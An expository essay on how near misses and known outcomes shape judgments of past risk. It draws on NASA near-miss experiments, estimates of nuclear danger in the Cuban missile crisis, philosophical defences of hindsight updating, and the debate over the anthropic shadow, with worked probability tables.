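*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) uses "near miss" only for good outcomes that depended on chance, and excludes last-minute heroic efforts to avert a crisis. Its findings therefore do not cover the year-2000 repairs, if those repairs prevented the failures.

In an earlier study by the same research group, *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) gave students, NASA employees and NASA contractors an account of a project manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft because time was short. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused trouble after launch, but the spacecraft survived because of the way it happened to be facing the sun. In a third, the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about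 as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

This is partly outcome bias, since the manager had made the same decisions each time. But the near miss, unlike the clean success, showed that the flaw was real and that only luck had saved the spacecraft. Participants who ignored this missed the best available warning about the next launch.

In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to decide whether a Mars rover should drive on through a dust storm or stop and wait. All participants saw data on failures, and some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read about the near misses felt that the risk was lower and chose to drive on more often. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish this felt risk from the calculated risk, because a person can accept a stated probability and still feel safer than it warrants.

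People do not always react to near misses in this way. In 2012 experiments by Tinsley and colleagues, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of the next hazard and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened did more to protect themselves. The pattern appeared in decisions about leaving home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

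Dillon's *Close encounters* calls the two kinds resilient and vulnerable near misses. Suppose a storm brings a tree down across an empty driveway. One neighbour notices that the house is undamaged and concludes that it can withstand storms of that strength. Another remembers that the children play in the driveway most afternoons, and has the other trees cut back. Both have their facts right, but the first has thought about what protected the family and the second about how easily someone could have been hurt.

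Experience of hazards gives only limited protection against complacency after a near miss. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes studies, published in 2011, in which professional risk experts and members of the public took less protective action after near misses involving floods or possible hurricanes.

Evidence from a real evacuation is less clear. In 1996, Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina, and Hurricane Fran followed later that season. Dillon reports that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who had been through the first false alarm would be less willing to leave the second time, but did not find one. People may be more careful when a real storm is approaching than when they answer a questionnaire, where their choice has no consequences.

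These studies are also limited as evidence about hindsight because they all measure how people judge the next hazard, or the manager, rather than how likely they think disaster was last time. Someone could decline to evacuate because the house has survived three storms and still believe that the third nearly destroyed it. But the reasoning that lowers an estimate of the risk from the next storm would also lower an estimate for the last one, because both depend on how strong the house seems.

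### How reassuring a near miss should be

Feeling safer after a near miss can be rational. *Interpreting near misses*, from AIHA, an association of workplace health and safety professionals, describes two situations. In one, people know roughly how many near misses there are for every accident, so another near miss reminds them of a known danger. In the other, they don't know how often a near miss turns into an accident, so each one that ends harmlessly is evidence that the proportion is low.

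Both situations can be put into a simple calculation. The risk of an accident on any run of a machine is

P(accident) = P(incident) × P(accident given an incident),

where an incident is anything that starts to go wrong, and a near miss is an incident that does not become an accident. Suppose that an operator starts out knowing nothing about either probability and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each. The table gives her estimates after different records.

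| Record so far | Chance of an incident | Chance that an incident becomes an accident | Risk of an accident on the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runs | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Ten uneventful runs | 8.3% | 50% | 4.2% |
| Nine uneventful runs and one near miss | 16.7% | 33.3% | 5.6% |
| Ten near misses | 91.7% | 8.3% | 7.6% |

Ten runs without an accident should reassure her even if all ten were near misses, which would lower her estimate from 25% to 7.6%. Ten uneventful runs should reassure her more. If she already knew that one incident in ten becomes an accident, she would learn from near misses only that incidents are common, and ten of them would raise her estimate from 5% to about 9%.

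In the spacecraft experiment, participants who rated the manager as highly after a near miss as after a clean success judged poorly, because the near miss was worse news on any reasonable assumptions. The rover experiment is harder to judge because it compared people who knew about near misses with people who had no such information, rather than with people who knew of a clean record. Participants could reasonably have found the near-miss information reassuring if they thought the failure data left the odds uncertain, but not if the data settled the odds.

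Engineers use near misses by breaking an accident into steps and estimating how often each step occurs. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* illustrates this with Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Before July 2000, no Concorde passenger had died in a crash. Then a tyre burst on the runway and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Concorde's tyres had been failing at between ten and a hundred times the rate of other airliners', and more than 10% of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. The first two steps of the accident had already happened several times before any passenger died.

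Hellman, an engineer who has long studied nuclear risk, applies the same method to nuclear war. He compares each year of nuclear deterrence to the toss of a coin that has always come up tails, meaning no war. In his analogy, the coin balanced on its edge before falling in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, and this is evidence about how it is weighted.

### Estimates of the Cuban missile crisis

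In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, while his military advisers pressed for air strikes and an invasion. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

The Americans who managed the Cuban missile crisis later disagreed widely about how dangerous it had been. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, reported that the president had put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at 1 in 100. Douglas Dillon, another adviser, recalled that "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange". Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, remembered leaving the White House one evening afraid that he would not live to see another Saturday night.

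All of these estimates reached print after the crisis had ended peacefully, though they are often treated as estimates from the time. Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout that Hellman wrote for his students, dates Sorensen's book to 1965, McNamara's to 1986, and Dillon's remarks to an anniversary conference in 1987. Kennedy was dead by the time his figure appeared. The handout does cite one action that supports his figure, Kennedy's order during the crisis that the families of White House staff either leave Washington or stay near a telephone.

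Kennedy knew that there had been no war and still put the odds of one at a third or more, which is hard to explain if knowing the outcome always pulls estimates of a non-event towards zero. He may still have had hindsight bias, since his estimate might have been even higher during the crisis. He also had a reason to remember the danger as great, because that made his handling of the crisis look better. But Bundy had also helped to manage the crisis, and his estimate was at least 33 times lower.

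Kennedy and Dillon may have been estimating different things. Kennedy spoke of war and Dillon of a nuclear exchange, and according to Stanford University's handout, some of the remarks could refer to a conventional war between the two countries. Someone could consistently give war a one in three chance and a nuclear exchange a much smaller one. Dillon recalled a similar view, in which he thought military action was becoming increasingly necessary but did not expect it to turn nuclear.

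The disagreement greatly affects estimates of nuclear risk today. Hellman argues that the yearly risk of a major nuclear war is unlikely to be as low as 0.1%. He reasons that one crisis on this scale in 66 years implies about fifteen in a thousand years, and that at least one of those would probably lead to war. The probability of at least one war in fifteen crises is 99.8% with Kennedy's lower figure of one in three per crisis, but only 14% with Bundy's 1 in 100, which is too low to support Hellman's argument.

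In his earlier calculation for the handout, Hellman gave a crisis of this kind a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of nuclear weapons. He set aside Bundy's and Dillon's lower estimates because neither man had known about some of the Soviet weapons involved. That is a good reason to raise their estimates, but it does not show by how much. Kennedy had not known about these weapons either, so his figure is not obviously the right replacement.

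### When peace became certain and war became impossible

Professional observers of world politics also give inconsistent answers about how the crisis could have ended. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) asked such experts two sets of questions. They asked when some kind of peaceful ending had become inevitable and how likely such an ending had been on each earlier day. They also asked when every more violent ending had become impossible and how likely those endings had been on each earlier day.

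The crisis could end only peacefully or more violently, so peace became inevitable at the moment when all the violent endings became impossible. The two sets of answers should therefore agree on that moment, and their probabilities for any earlier day should add up to 100%.

When the experts judged the violent endings as a single group, the totals were only a little above 100%. The researchers also had experts "unpack" the group into more specific possibilities, such as fighting confined to the Caribbean or fighting that spread elsewhere, with or without nuclear weapons. The probabilities of these separate endings added up to much more than the probability experts gave the group as a whole, which pushed the totals well above 100%.

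In a hypothetical example, an expert says that on 25 October 1962 there was a 70% chance of a peaceful ending, which leaves 30% for violence. She then considers four kinds of violent ending and gives each a 15% chance, for a total of 60%. Her estimate of the risk of violence has doubled, although she has learned nothing new about 1962 between the two answers.

Psychologists have found similar effects in many other judgments. A broad heading such as "war" does not bring every route to war to mind, and specific descriptions remind people of reasons they had overlooked. This can correct an estimate that was too low, but it can also push the estimate too high, because almost any detailed story sounds possible and people are reluctant to give a possible story a probability close to zero. With enough stories, even very small probabilities assigned out of caution add up to a large total.

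The result complicates the advice to consider how events could have turned out differently. In experiments by Sanna and colleagues, asking people to think of ten alternatives backfired. Tetlock and Lebow's experts were given specific endings to judge, which may be why a longer list raised their estimates. An organiser could therefore raise or lower a group's estimate of a past danger by choosing whether to supply the alternatives or ask the group to think of them.

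Rescaling the answers is a partial solution. The expert's 70% and 60% would become about 54% and 46%, which add up to 100%. But if she had divided the violent endings into eight kinds and given each 10%, the rescaled risk of violence would have been 53% instead of 46%. Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking both questions and making experts reconcile their answers. This takes longer but forces them to decide which of their claims they believe.

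Some experts were strongly committed to a general theory of world politics, such as the theory that nuclear deterrence keeps rational leaders from fighting each other, and liked to settle on firm explanations. They were more likely to reject the idea that a historical outcome had nearly been different, at least when their theory already explained it. More open-minded experts avoided that mistake but risked the opposite one. The more effort people put into exploring alternative histories, the more likely they were to assign too much probability to too many of them.

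In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Tetlock reported that experts who had predicted an event that did not happen often said that it almost had, although experts resisted the same kind of claim when it threatened their theories. Someone who spent years warning of a disaster therefore has a motive to find near misses in the record, and someone who dismissed the warnings has a motive to explain those near misses away. The two could disagree about how close the disaster came even if they agreed on all the facts.

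### Luck and the archives

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that scholars and governments have underrated luck in nuclear crises. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) reviews the limits on predicting or controlling such crises and traces three failures to learn from them. It also challenges the common assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. If they did, each crisis that ended peacefully would be further evidence that leaders can control crises. But if some crises ended peacefully by luck, confidence in their control is misplaced and dangerous, because it makes leaders more willing to risk the next one.

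His main case is France. He drew on previously unused documents to study how the French understood the Cuban crisis, and he finds that some of the sources of overconfidence were especially acute there.

Several incidents from 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the crisis, support his view. In one, an American U-2 spy plane on a mission over the Arctic got lost and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters, armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the crisis, left Alaska to protect it. Hellman cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who concluded that the only remaining control on these weapons was the discipline of individual pilots. The Soviet fighters never reached the U-2 or its escorts. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had chosen this confrontation, and their caution was not what stopped it from going further.

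Another incident that day is harder to classify. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a member of the crew, the captain thought war might already have begun and ordered the torpedo armed, but another officer talked him out of it. This was luck if that officer was on board only by chance, but closer to a safety system that worked if Soviet practice deliberately put more than one senior officer in a position to object.

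Hellman suggests a probability of around 25% that the crew would have used the torpedo, partly because one of the two officers involved wanted to. He more or less admits that this is little better than a guess. The story relies heavily on one crew member's account, and it became famous because it was so alarming. Other submarine captains faced similar pressure that month but, as far as anyone knows, did not come as close to using a torpedo.

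The history of this evidence also suggests that hindsight does not always make an avoided disaster look less likely. Americans learned about the torpedoes only in 2002, forty years after the crisis. In 1992 they had learned that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Kennedy and most of his advisers did not know this when they initially favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. McNamara later said that the invasion force would almost certainly have met nuclear fire.

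The released recordings of Kennedy's meetings revealed another danger. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, officials apparently did not realise that covert expeditions against Cuba could have made Soviet and Cuban forces think an American attack was beginning. In *Facing Nuclear War*, Lebow and Pelopidas (2023) study how the crisis could have gone differently and conclude that the risks of unintended and runaway escalation were higher than scholars generally assume.

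These discoveries are good reasons to raise an estimate of the chance of nuclear war in 1962. They have less bearing on the probability warranted by the evidence at the time, but they could still affect it. According to Stanford University's handout, Kennedy's advisers should have considered the possibility of battlefield nuclear weapons even without proof. If so, the evidence of 1962 supported a higher estimate than Bundy's or Dillon's.

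The Los Angeles Times article *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents* reports that in 1989 Bundy still thought the risk had been fairly small, though greater than at any other time, because both leaders understood what a nuclear exchange would mean. A recent Moscow conference on the crisis had not fundamentally changed his view. The battlefield weapons and the torpedoes had not yet come to light, so it would be unfair to call him stubborn.

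The archives also contain evidence of caution. According to a history quoted in the handout and based on Soviet documents, the defence minister did not sign a draft order that would have let the commander in Cuba use battlefield nuclear weapons if he lost contact with Moscow during an invasion. When Soviet leaders expected an American attack, they first took steps to prevent an accidental nuclear exchange. In 1987, the former secretary of state Dean Rusk disclosed that Kennedy had prepared a way to offer a public trade of American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba if all else failed. Such evidence should lower the estimate of the risk, but historians and journalists may give it less attention because a leader's private willingness to compromise makes a less memorable story than a hidden torpedo.

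Overall, the later evidence still fairly clearly suggests that the danger was greater than it had seemed. A fair-minded judge in 1985 and another in 2005 would both have known that the crisis ended peacefully, but the second would have had good reason to rate the danger higher. If the Soviet Union had kept its records closed, the second judge would have had far less reason to disagree with the first.

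## What survival can legitimately teach about past risk

Even without new archival evidence, someone judging the Cuban missile crisis today knows how it ended, which nobody knew at the time, and it would be a mistake to ignore that completely. Fischhoff conceded this in 1975, using the example of a judge who already knew of four wars indistinguishable from the Gurkha war in Nepal, two of them won by the Gurkhas. After learning that the Gurkhas had won again, this judge could properly raise the probability of a Gurkha victory above 50%. He might also learn from the outcome how much the heat and cold had mattered, or something about colonial wars in general.

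Fischhoff doubted that his students were learning in this way, but the size of their shift does not prove him right. If a reader gives an outcome 25%, and her estimate deserves as much weight as a record of six similar wars, one more war with that ending should raise it to about 36%. That rise of about 11 points is almost exactly the average shift he found. A better reason for doubt is that he asked for probabilities based on the passage alone. In two of the six runs he also asked students what they had relied on, and those who knew an ending reported relying less on the passage and more on outside knowledge than those who did not.

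### An outcome as evidence about earlier evidence

Fischhoff's concession is about chance, whereas Hedden defends hindsight shifts in judgments of what the earlier evidence supported.

One of his arguments relies on what case files leave out. In a study of a train derailment, mock jurors read expert testimony about possible causes, an official declaration that the track was hazardous and the railway company's appeal against it. A long-serving railway employee would still have known things that no briefing could convey. Likewise, a therapist whose patient talks of hurting someone has watched him say it. A derailment or an attack is therefore some evidence that what these people knew pointed towards danger.

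The inference assumes that evidence is usually not misleading. Hedden points out that anyone who denies this will struggle to avoid scepticism about everything. He allows exceptions, such as a world where a demon plants false clues.

His other argument applies even to a judge who has all the evidence, because she may not be sure what it supports. Suppose she has raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer but cannot remember which of two ways to write one step of the analysis is correct. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9% probability of cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. She thinks each is equally likely to be right, so she puts the person's risk at 50%. If she then learns that the person has the cancer, she should be almost certain that the version that gave 99.9% was correct.

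One might object that this shift only makes up for a failure of reasoning, since a perfect reasoner would have known the right formula all along. Hedden replies that if hindsight bias is irrational only in this sense, it is much less embarrassing than psychologists have suggested, because nobody expects people to be perfect reasoners. He also doubts the objection itself. Even someone who never makes a mistake could have good reason to suspect she has, for example after hearing that her coffee contained a drug that causes subtle errors of logic in 99% of people.

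Sanchirico (2003) presented an earlier version of this idea in legal scholarship. In *Finding Error*, he distinguished hindsight about one's own past estimate from hindsight about another person's, and defended using outcomes to judge what others thought. The outcome informs one's own estimate, which is then used to infer the other person's.

Dorst, in *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, extends Hedden's argument to people's memories of their own opinions. He asks readers to guess how confident his brother is that Dorst likes broccoli. A reader who guesses 60% should raise that guess on learning that Dorst does like it, because his brother probably knows. According to Dorst, people should treat their own earlier opinions the same way if they are unsure exactly what those opinions were and trust them to be correlated with the truth. He proves that a hindsight shift is rational for such a person,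 but the proof establishes only the direction of the shift.

With one further assumption, it is possible to calculate the size too. Let X be the earlier probability, which the judge does not know exactly. Her best estimate of X is m, and s is the standard deviation of her uncertainty about it. Assume that she trusts X completely, so that if she learned that X was 30% and nothing else, she would give the event 30% herself. Then her new estimate of X should be

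m + s²/m, if the event happened,

m − s²/(1 − m), if it did not.

If she knows X exactly, s is zero and she should not move. The more uncertain she is, the further she may move.

### Which experiments the argument explains

Hedden's argument about unseen evidence fits the studies of juries and medical reviewers best, because real decision makers knew more than the file contains. It fits Fischhoff's first experiment poorly, because the evidence there was a passage that every student had read in full. The students could still have been unsure what the passage supported, so the argument about evidence that is hard to interpret could still apply.

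In Fischhoff's third experiment, knowing an outcome raised students' guesses about other people's answers by 8.7 points on average. Under the formula, a shift that large is justified for an outcome that starts at 25% if the students were unsure of the others' typical answer by about 15 points. If they were unsure by 10 points, the justified shift was only 4 points. A good part of this result could therefore be reasonable, though probably not all of it, because complete trust in other students' judgment is a generous assumption.

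Learning from the outcome does less to justify the shift in students' recalled forecasts about President Nixon's trips, where a forecast of 30% was typically remembered as about 65% if the event happened. To justify that shift, a student would have to be unsure of her own forecast by about 32 points, more than if every figure from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely. Few students can have forgotten their forecasts that thoroughly within two weeks.

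Yopchick and Kim's experiment on the fictional battle is also hard to reconcile with Hedden's account. The victory was equally good evidence whether the extra fact explained it or was irrelevant, yet the bias appeared only when the fact explained it. If people were drawing the inference Hedden describes, the bias should have appeared in both cases.

The argument doesn't apply to gambles with known odds, such as Baron and Hershey's roulette bets. Dorst agrees that hindsight shifts are irrational when people have clear evidence of the objective probabilities, and he cites some experimental evidence that the bias shrinks or vanishes in those conditions. That would suggest that people respond partly to how much there is to learn.

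In his reply to Hedden, *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, Mikkel Gerken concludes that there is ample evidence for both biases, partly because psychologists have often designed their studies with such principles in mind. Baron and Hershey's fixed odds are a good example. Hughes, in *Evidence and Bias*, makes the more modest criticism that people may give the outcome too much weight even if it deserves some. Hedden accepts this and adds that a person might shift her judgment for bad reasons, such as to protect her self-esteem.

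These replies do not refute Hedden's main point, but they shift the dispute to how much an outcome should affect a judgment. Hedden and Dorst (2021) argue in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence* that nearly every piece of evidence is partly evidence about what it is rational to think. If so, an outcome is ordinary evidence, and its proper effect depends on its strength.

Hedden suspects that hiding outcomes from jurors may be a mistake. That would follow only if jurors who know the outcome tend to shift their estimates of the risk by about the right amount. A court or hospital that doubts this could ask reviewers to estimate the risk before and after learning the outcome, to see how far each reviewer's estimate moved.

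### How much one survival should change an estimate

The formula also applies when X is the unknown chance of an event. If a disaster did not happen, the estimate of its chance should fall by s²/(1 − m), which is usually small.

Suppose that the risk of some disaster was either 1% or 10%, and that a judge thinks the two equally likely. Survival had a probability of 99% if the risk was low and 90% if it was high. It therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and the probability of the higher figure falls from 50% to 47.6%. The effect is much larger when one of the possibilities made survival unlikely:

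| Possible risks, equally likely at first | Factor in favour of the lower risk | Probability of the higher risk after survival | Average risk before | Average risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 10% | 1.1 | 47.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| 1% or 50% | 2.0 | 33.6% | 25.5% | 17.4% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 999 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% |

Two people who both estimate a risk at 5% can rightly respond to survival in different ways. One is confident that the chance of disaster was about 5%, as with a well-studied operation, so survival should leave her estimate almost unchanged. The other thinks there is a 5% probability that disaster was certain and a 95% probability that there was no danger. His estimate should fall to zero, because survival rules out the possibility that disaster was certain.

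Survival therefore justifies a large fall in estimated risk only for someone who seriously thought beforehand that the risk might be high. A judge who put the risk at 10% and never thought it could exceed 20% cannot justify lowering her estimate below 8.9% on the basis of survival alone. If she says 3%, she has either learned something else or made a mistake. For a small risk, bias can be harder to detect. Hindsight bias of ordinary size would lower an estimate of 3% to about 2.2%, if it affects non-events at all. The same fall would be correct for someone who had thought there was a 10% chance that the risk was 30% and a 90% chance that there was none. An observer who knew only the two estimates could not tell the biased judge from the rational one, but could if both had said beforehand how likely they thought each level of risk was.

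Researchers may later discover why a disaster did not happen, or find that a feared mechanism could never have worked. Such discoveries can justify a much lower estimate of the past risk, just as the discovery of the battlefield weapons in Cuba justified a higher one. A judge who cannot name such a discovery can justify only the small reduction that survival supports.

A judge also has to be clear about which of the three questions she is answering. Survival can justify lowering her estimate of the chance. It can justify lowering her estimate of the warranted probability only to the extent that she is unsure what the old evidence was or what it supported. It should not change her account of a stated forecast that she can look up.

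If the 1% and 10% are total risks for the whole period, its length makes no difference, and even a century without disaster favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.1. If they are instead yearly risks, and the years are independent, each safe year multiplies the odds in favour of the lower risk by 1.1, so fifty safe years favour it by a factor of about 117. A long enough record of survival should then be overwhelming evidence that the yearly risk is low.

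### The anthropic shadow

Life on Earth has lasted for nearly four billion years, which suggests that natural events capable of ending it are very rare. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom rejected this inference in *Nature* in 2005, arguing that observers can only find that their own planet has survived, however often such events strike elsewhere. If intelligent life needs at least 4.6 billion years to develop, on their view Earth's survival could not rule out even that a typical cosmic neighbourhood is sterilised every thousand years.

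In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom developed the idea and coined the term *anthropic shadow* for the set of past catastrophes that no one could observe because they would have left no observers. They claimed that it leads people who rely on the historical record to underestimate the danger, especially for deadlier events. For events that would certainly have killed everyone, they wrote that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" (quoted in Thomas 2024, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*).

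Thomas, a philosopher, thinks the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that it does not matter in itself that they could not have had different evidence.

Thomas uses a fishing net to explain why the opposite view is attractive. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net whose holes are six inches wide, and catches only fish longer than six inches. She has learned little about smaller fish, because her net could not have held them. An Earth with no fatal catastrophes in its past looks similar. Thomas then supposes that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, and that Sarah knows this. She still could not have caught a small fish, but the wide holes are now strong evidence that there are none.

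Another of his examples is about survivorship. David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has died of a heart attack. He learns nothing about the diet from this, because he would have found ten such people even if it were fairly unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, he would have had good evidence for the diet. The ten centenarians might have identical medical histories in both cases, but only the first method guaranteed that David would end up with survivors.

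### Jack and the supervolcano

Thomas adapts a model from the 2010 article to find out which of these cases resembles life on Earth. One person lives in each generation until extinction. Before each generation, a supervolcano erupts with chance P, and life survives each eruption with chance Q. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, knows Q and wants to estimate P by counting the past eruptions in the geological record.

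Ćirković and his colleagues considered a case in which each generation has a 50% chance of an eruption and life has a 10% chance of surviving one. Each generation then has a 5% chance of an eruption that life survives and a 50% chance of no eruption, so life has a 55% chance of getting through. Among the histories that reach the present, eruptions therefore occurred in about one in eleven generations (5/55). The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the frequency in the record.

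Thomas accepts this arithmetic but denies that Jack should multiply the frequency he observes by 5.5. The calculation uses a known chance of eruption to predict what survivors will probably see. Jack has to infer that chance from what he sees, and he must also account for how improbable his survival would have been if eruptions were common.

A short record shows the difference. Suppose Jack is in the eleventh generation and finds one eruption in the record, with Q still at 10%. He compares the hypothesis that P is 1/11, the observed frequency, with the hypothesis that it is 1/2.

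| What happened | Probability if P is 1/11 | Probability if P is 1/2 | Which value it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all eleven generations | 39% | 0.14% | 1/11, by a factor of 281 |
| One eruption, given that life survives | 9.9% | 38.6% | 1/2, by a factor of 3.9 |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.054% | 1/11, by a factor of 72 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow, which, taken alone, suggests that eruptions are more common than the record implies. But Jack's survival is much stronger evidence against this, so the whole record favours the observed frequency by a factor of 72. If someone tossed a coin eleven times, with nobody's life at stake, and saw one head, the result would favour a 1/11 chance of heads over 1/2 by exactly the same factor.

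The match is no accident. For any value p of the eruption chance, the probability of k eruptions in n generations, none of them fatal, is

[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ.

Everything before the final factor is the binomial formula for the probability of k heads in n coin tosses. This probability is highest when p equals the observed frequency k/n, and the peak narrows as the record grows. The final factor, qᵏ, is the probability that life survives all k eruptions. It depends on k, which Jack has counted, but not on p, so it reduces the likelihood of every value of p by the same proportion and does not affect how they compare.

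Thomas compares q to a dog that sometimes barks when a coin lands heads. Once the dog's owner has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence.

The same reasoning covers the extreme case in which every eruption is fatal. Jack can then be sure, without examining any rocks, that there were no eruptions. Thomas says that if Jack lives in a late generation, he should still conclude that P is close to zero, as anyone would about the chance of heads after a thousand tails in a row. In both cases, zero is probably a slight underestimate.

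Thomas's result concerns long records. With few generations, Jack's estimate depends heavily on what he believed before he looked, and after a single generation he is like the judge who could only move from 50% to 47.6%. Thomas removes one reason to discount survival as evidence, but a single survival still isn't strong evidence.

### Jill the Martian

Thomas uses a second character, Jill, to argue that Jack can treat the Earth's survival as evidence even though he could not have observed a fatal eruption. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction, and knows everything Jack knows about the Earth's history. She would have lived to see the Earth destroyed, so she can treat its survival as evidence. Jack and Jill agree on every fact about the eruptions, and each knows that both of them exist. The only relevant thing Jack knows that Jill does not is "I am Jack", and it is hard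 to see why that should make eruptions more likely.

A more technical worry affects Jill too. A fatal eruption reduces the number of people who ever live, and some philosophers think this matters when a person works out the probability of finding herself alive at a particular time. A man who does not yet know who he is might think it equally likely that the world contains ten people or a hundred. If he then learns that he is Jacob, he should think the smaller world ten times as likely as the larger, because his chance of being Jacob was one in ten in the smaller world and one in a hundred in the larger. So if a coin toss decided the size of the world, he cannot give heads a probability of 50% both before and after learning his name.

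Thomas would keep the 50% figure for the normal situation, in which people know who they are, and accept whatever figure results for the bizarre one. He expects others to dispute this choice, but it is reasonable, because the alternative would make ordinary judgments about coins depend on how many people might be born as a result of each toss.

Thomas finds the same omission in two attempts to correct for the shadow. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) estimated the natural extinction rate from the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. If the rate is constant, that record supports a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of 7 in 100,000. But they worried that a species might need a long time before any of its members could study the past. In the extreme case where this takes the full 200,000 years, the record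 provides no information about the rate under their correction. According to Thomas, the correction leaves out the fact that humans lasted long enough to become observers, which is itself good evidence of a low rate. When he includes it, he gets the original estimates again.

Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the anthropic shadow by using the date at which the Earth formed. They considered events such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy all planets in its neighbourhood and prevent new ones from forming. If such events were frequent, observers would tend to live on planets that had formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they inferred, at 95% confidence, that the typical time between such events is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas calculates that the absence of any such event for 13.7 billion years supports a higher minimum of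 about 4.5 billion years at the same confidence level, so the attempt to avoid the shadow made the universe look more dangerous than the full evidence suggests.

### Two guns

Toby Crisford reached a similar conclusion in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum before Thomas's paper appeared. Crisford replaces extinction with a catastrophe that may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky will on average have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies. But once they have counted the catastrophes, the colour of the sky should not affect their estimate of the rate, for the same reason that the dog's silence does not matter.

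Crisford uses a game of Russian roulette to test a possible defence of the anthropic shadow, which is that people should treat their own existence as certain and learn nothing from it, because nobody can observe being dead. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Crisford thinks the player should now be almost sure of having picked the safer gun, as in the last row of the table of possible risks. Someone who treats survival as certain must say that the odds are still 50–50.

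Jonas Moss, a commenter, initially accepted that consequence. He argued that a person who can only observe worlds in which she is alive must restrict her calculations to those worlds. He did not find the roulette example persuasive, or even strange, and warned against trusting intuition about probability, which often goes wrong in such puzzles.

Crisford replied with an argument that depends less on intuition. Suppose the players must take a second turn and may change guns. A player who has learned nothing from surviving has no reason to prefer either gun, so he would switch for a trivial bribe. If he switches, he is certain to fire the dangerous gun in one of the two rounds, and his chance of surviving both is about 1 in 1,000. A player who keeps the same gun survives both rounds about half the time. Any outsider betting on the game would therefore back the player who keeps his gun.

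Moss then gave up his objection. He said it looked incoherent to treat existence as certain when learning about the guns but not when deciding what to do next, and he marked his original comment as one he no longer endorsed. He was still uncomfortable with "pretending we could have observed non-existence". Many people find the argument odd for the same reason, but this discomfort is not a reason to switch guns.

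Crisford applies the same test to a choice between two planets. One suffers catastrophes far more often than the other, but nobody knows which. People whose planet has had few catastrophes should stay there. Someone who dismissed that record as an effect of the anthropic shadow might move to the more dangerous planet.

### When the shadow returns

Crisford, who describes his own view as extremely uncertain, found one set of assumptions under which the original argument works. There must be a very large number of inhabited planets, and people must reason as if they were randomly chosen from a group of observers, called a reference class, that includes only those living at the same point in their planet's history.

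The supervolcano model shows why both assumptions matter. Out of a million planets like Jack's, about 391,000 still have life in the eleventh generation if P is 1/11, and about 1,400 do if P is 1/2. Somebody is alive in that generation either way, so if Jack thinks of himself as a random member of it, he learns nothing about P from its existence. The factor of 281 then disappears, and only the factor of 3.9 in favour of frequent eruptions remains.

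Other ways of counting observers give different answers for the same record of one eruption in eleven generations:

| How Jack reasons about himself | What his record favours |
|---|---|
| As a random observer from the eleventh generation | P = 1/2, by a factor of 3.9 |
| As a random observer from any generation, past or future | P = 1/11, by a factor of 7.8 |
| With existence itself counting as evidence for more observers | P = 1/11, by a factor of 72 |

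The last row uses the self-indication assumption, under which a person should think her existence more likely in a world with more observers. This assumption restores exactly the ordinary answer, though Crisford notes that it has unattractive consequences elsewhere.

The middle row still favours rare eruptions, but less strongly, because safer planets have more future generations, so Jack would be less likely to be in such an early one. This is a form of the doomsday argument: the human future is probably short, because otherwise people alive today would be unusually early. Crisford considers it distinct from the anthropic shadow, although both make the danger look greater.

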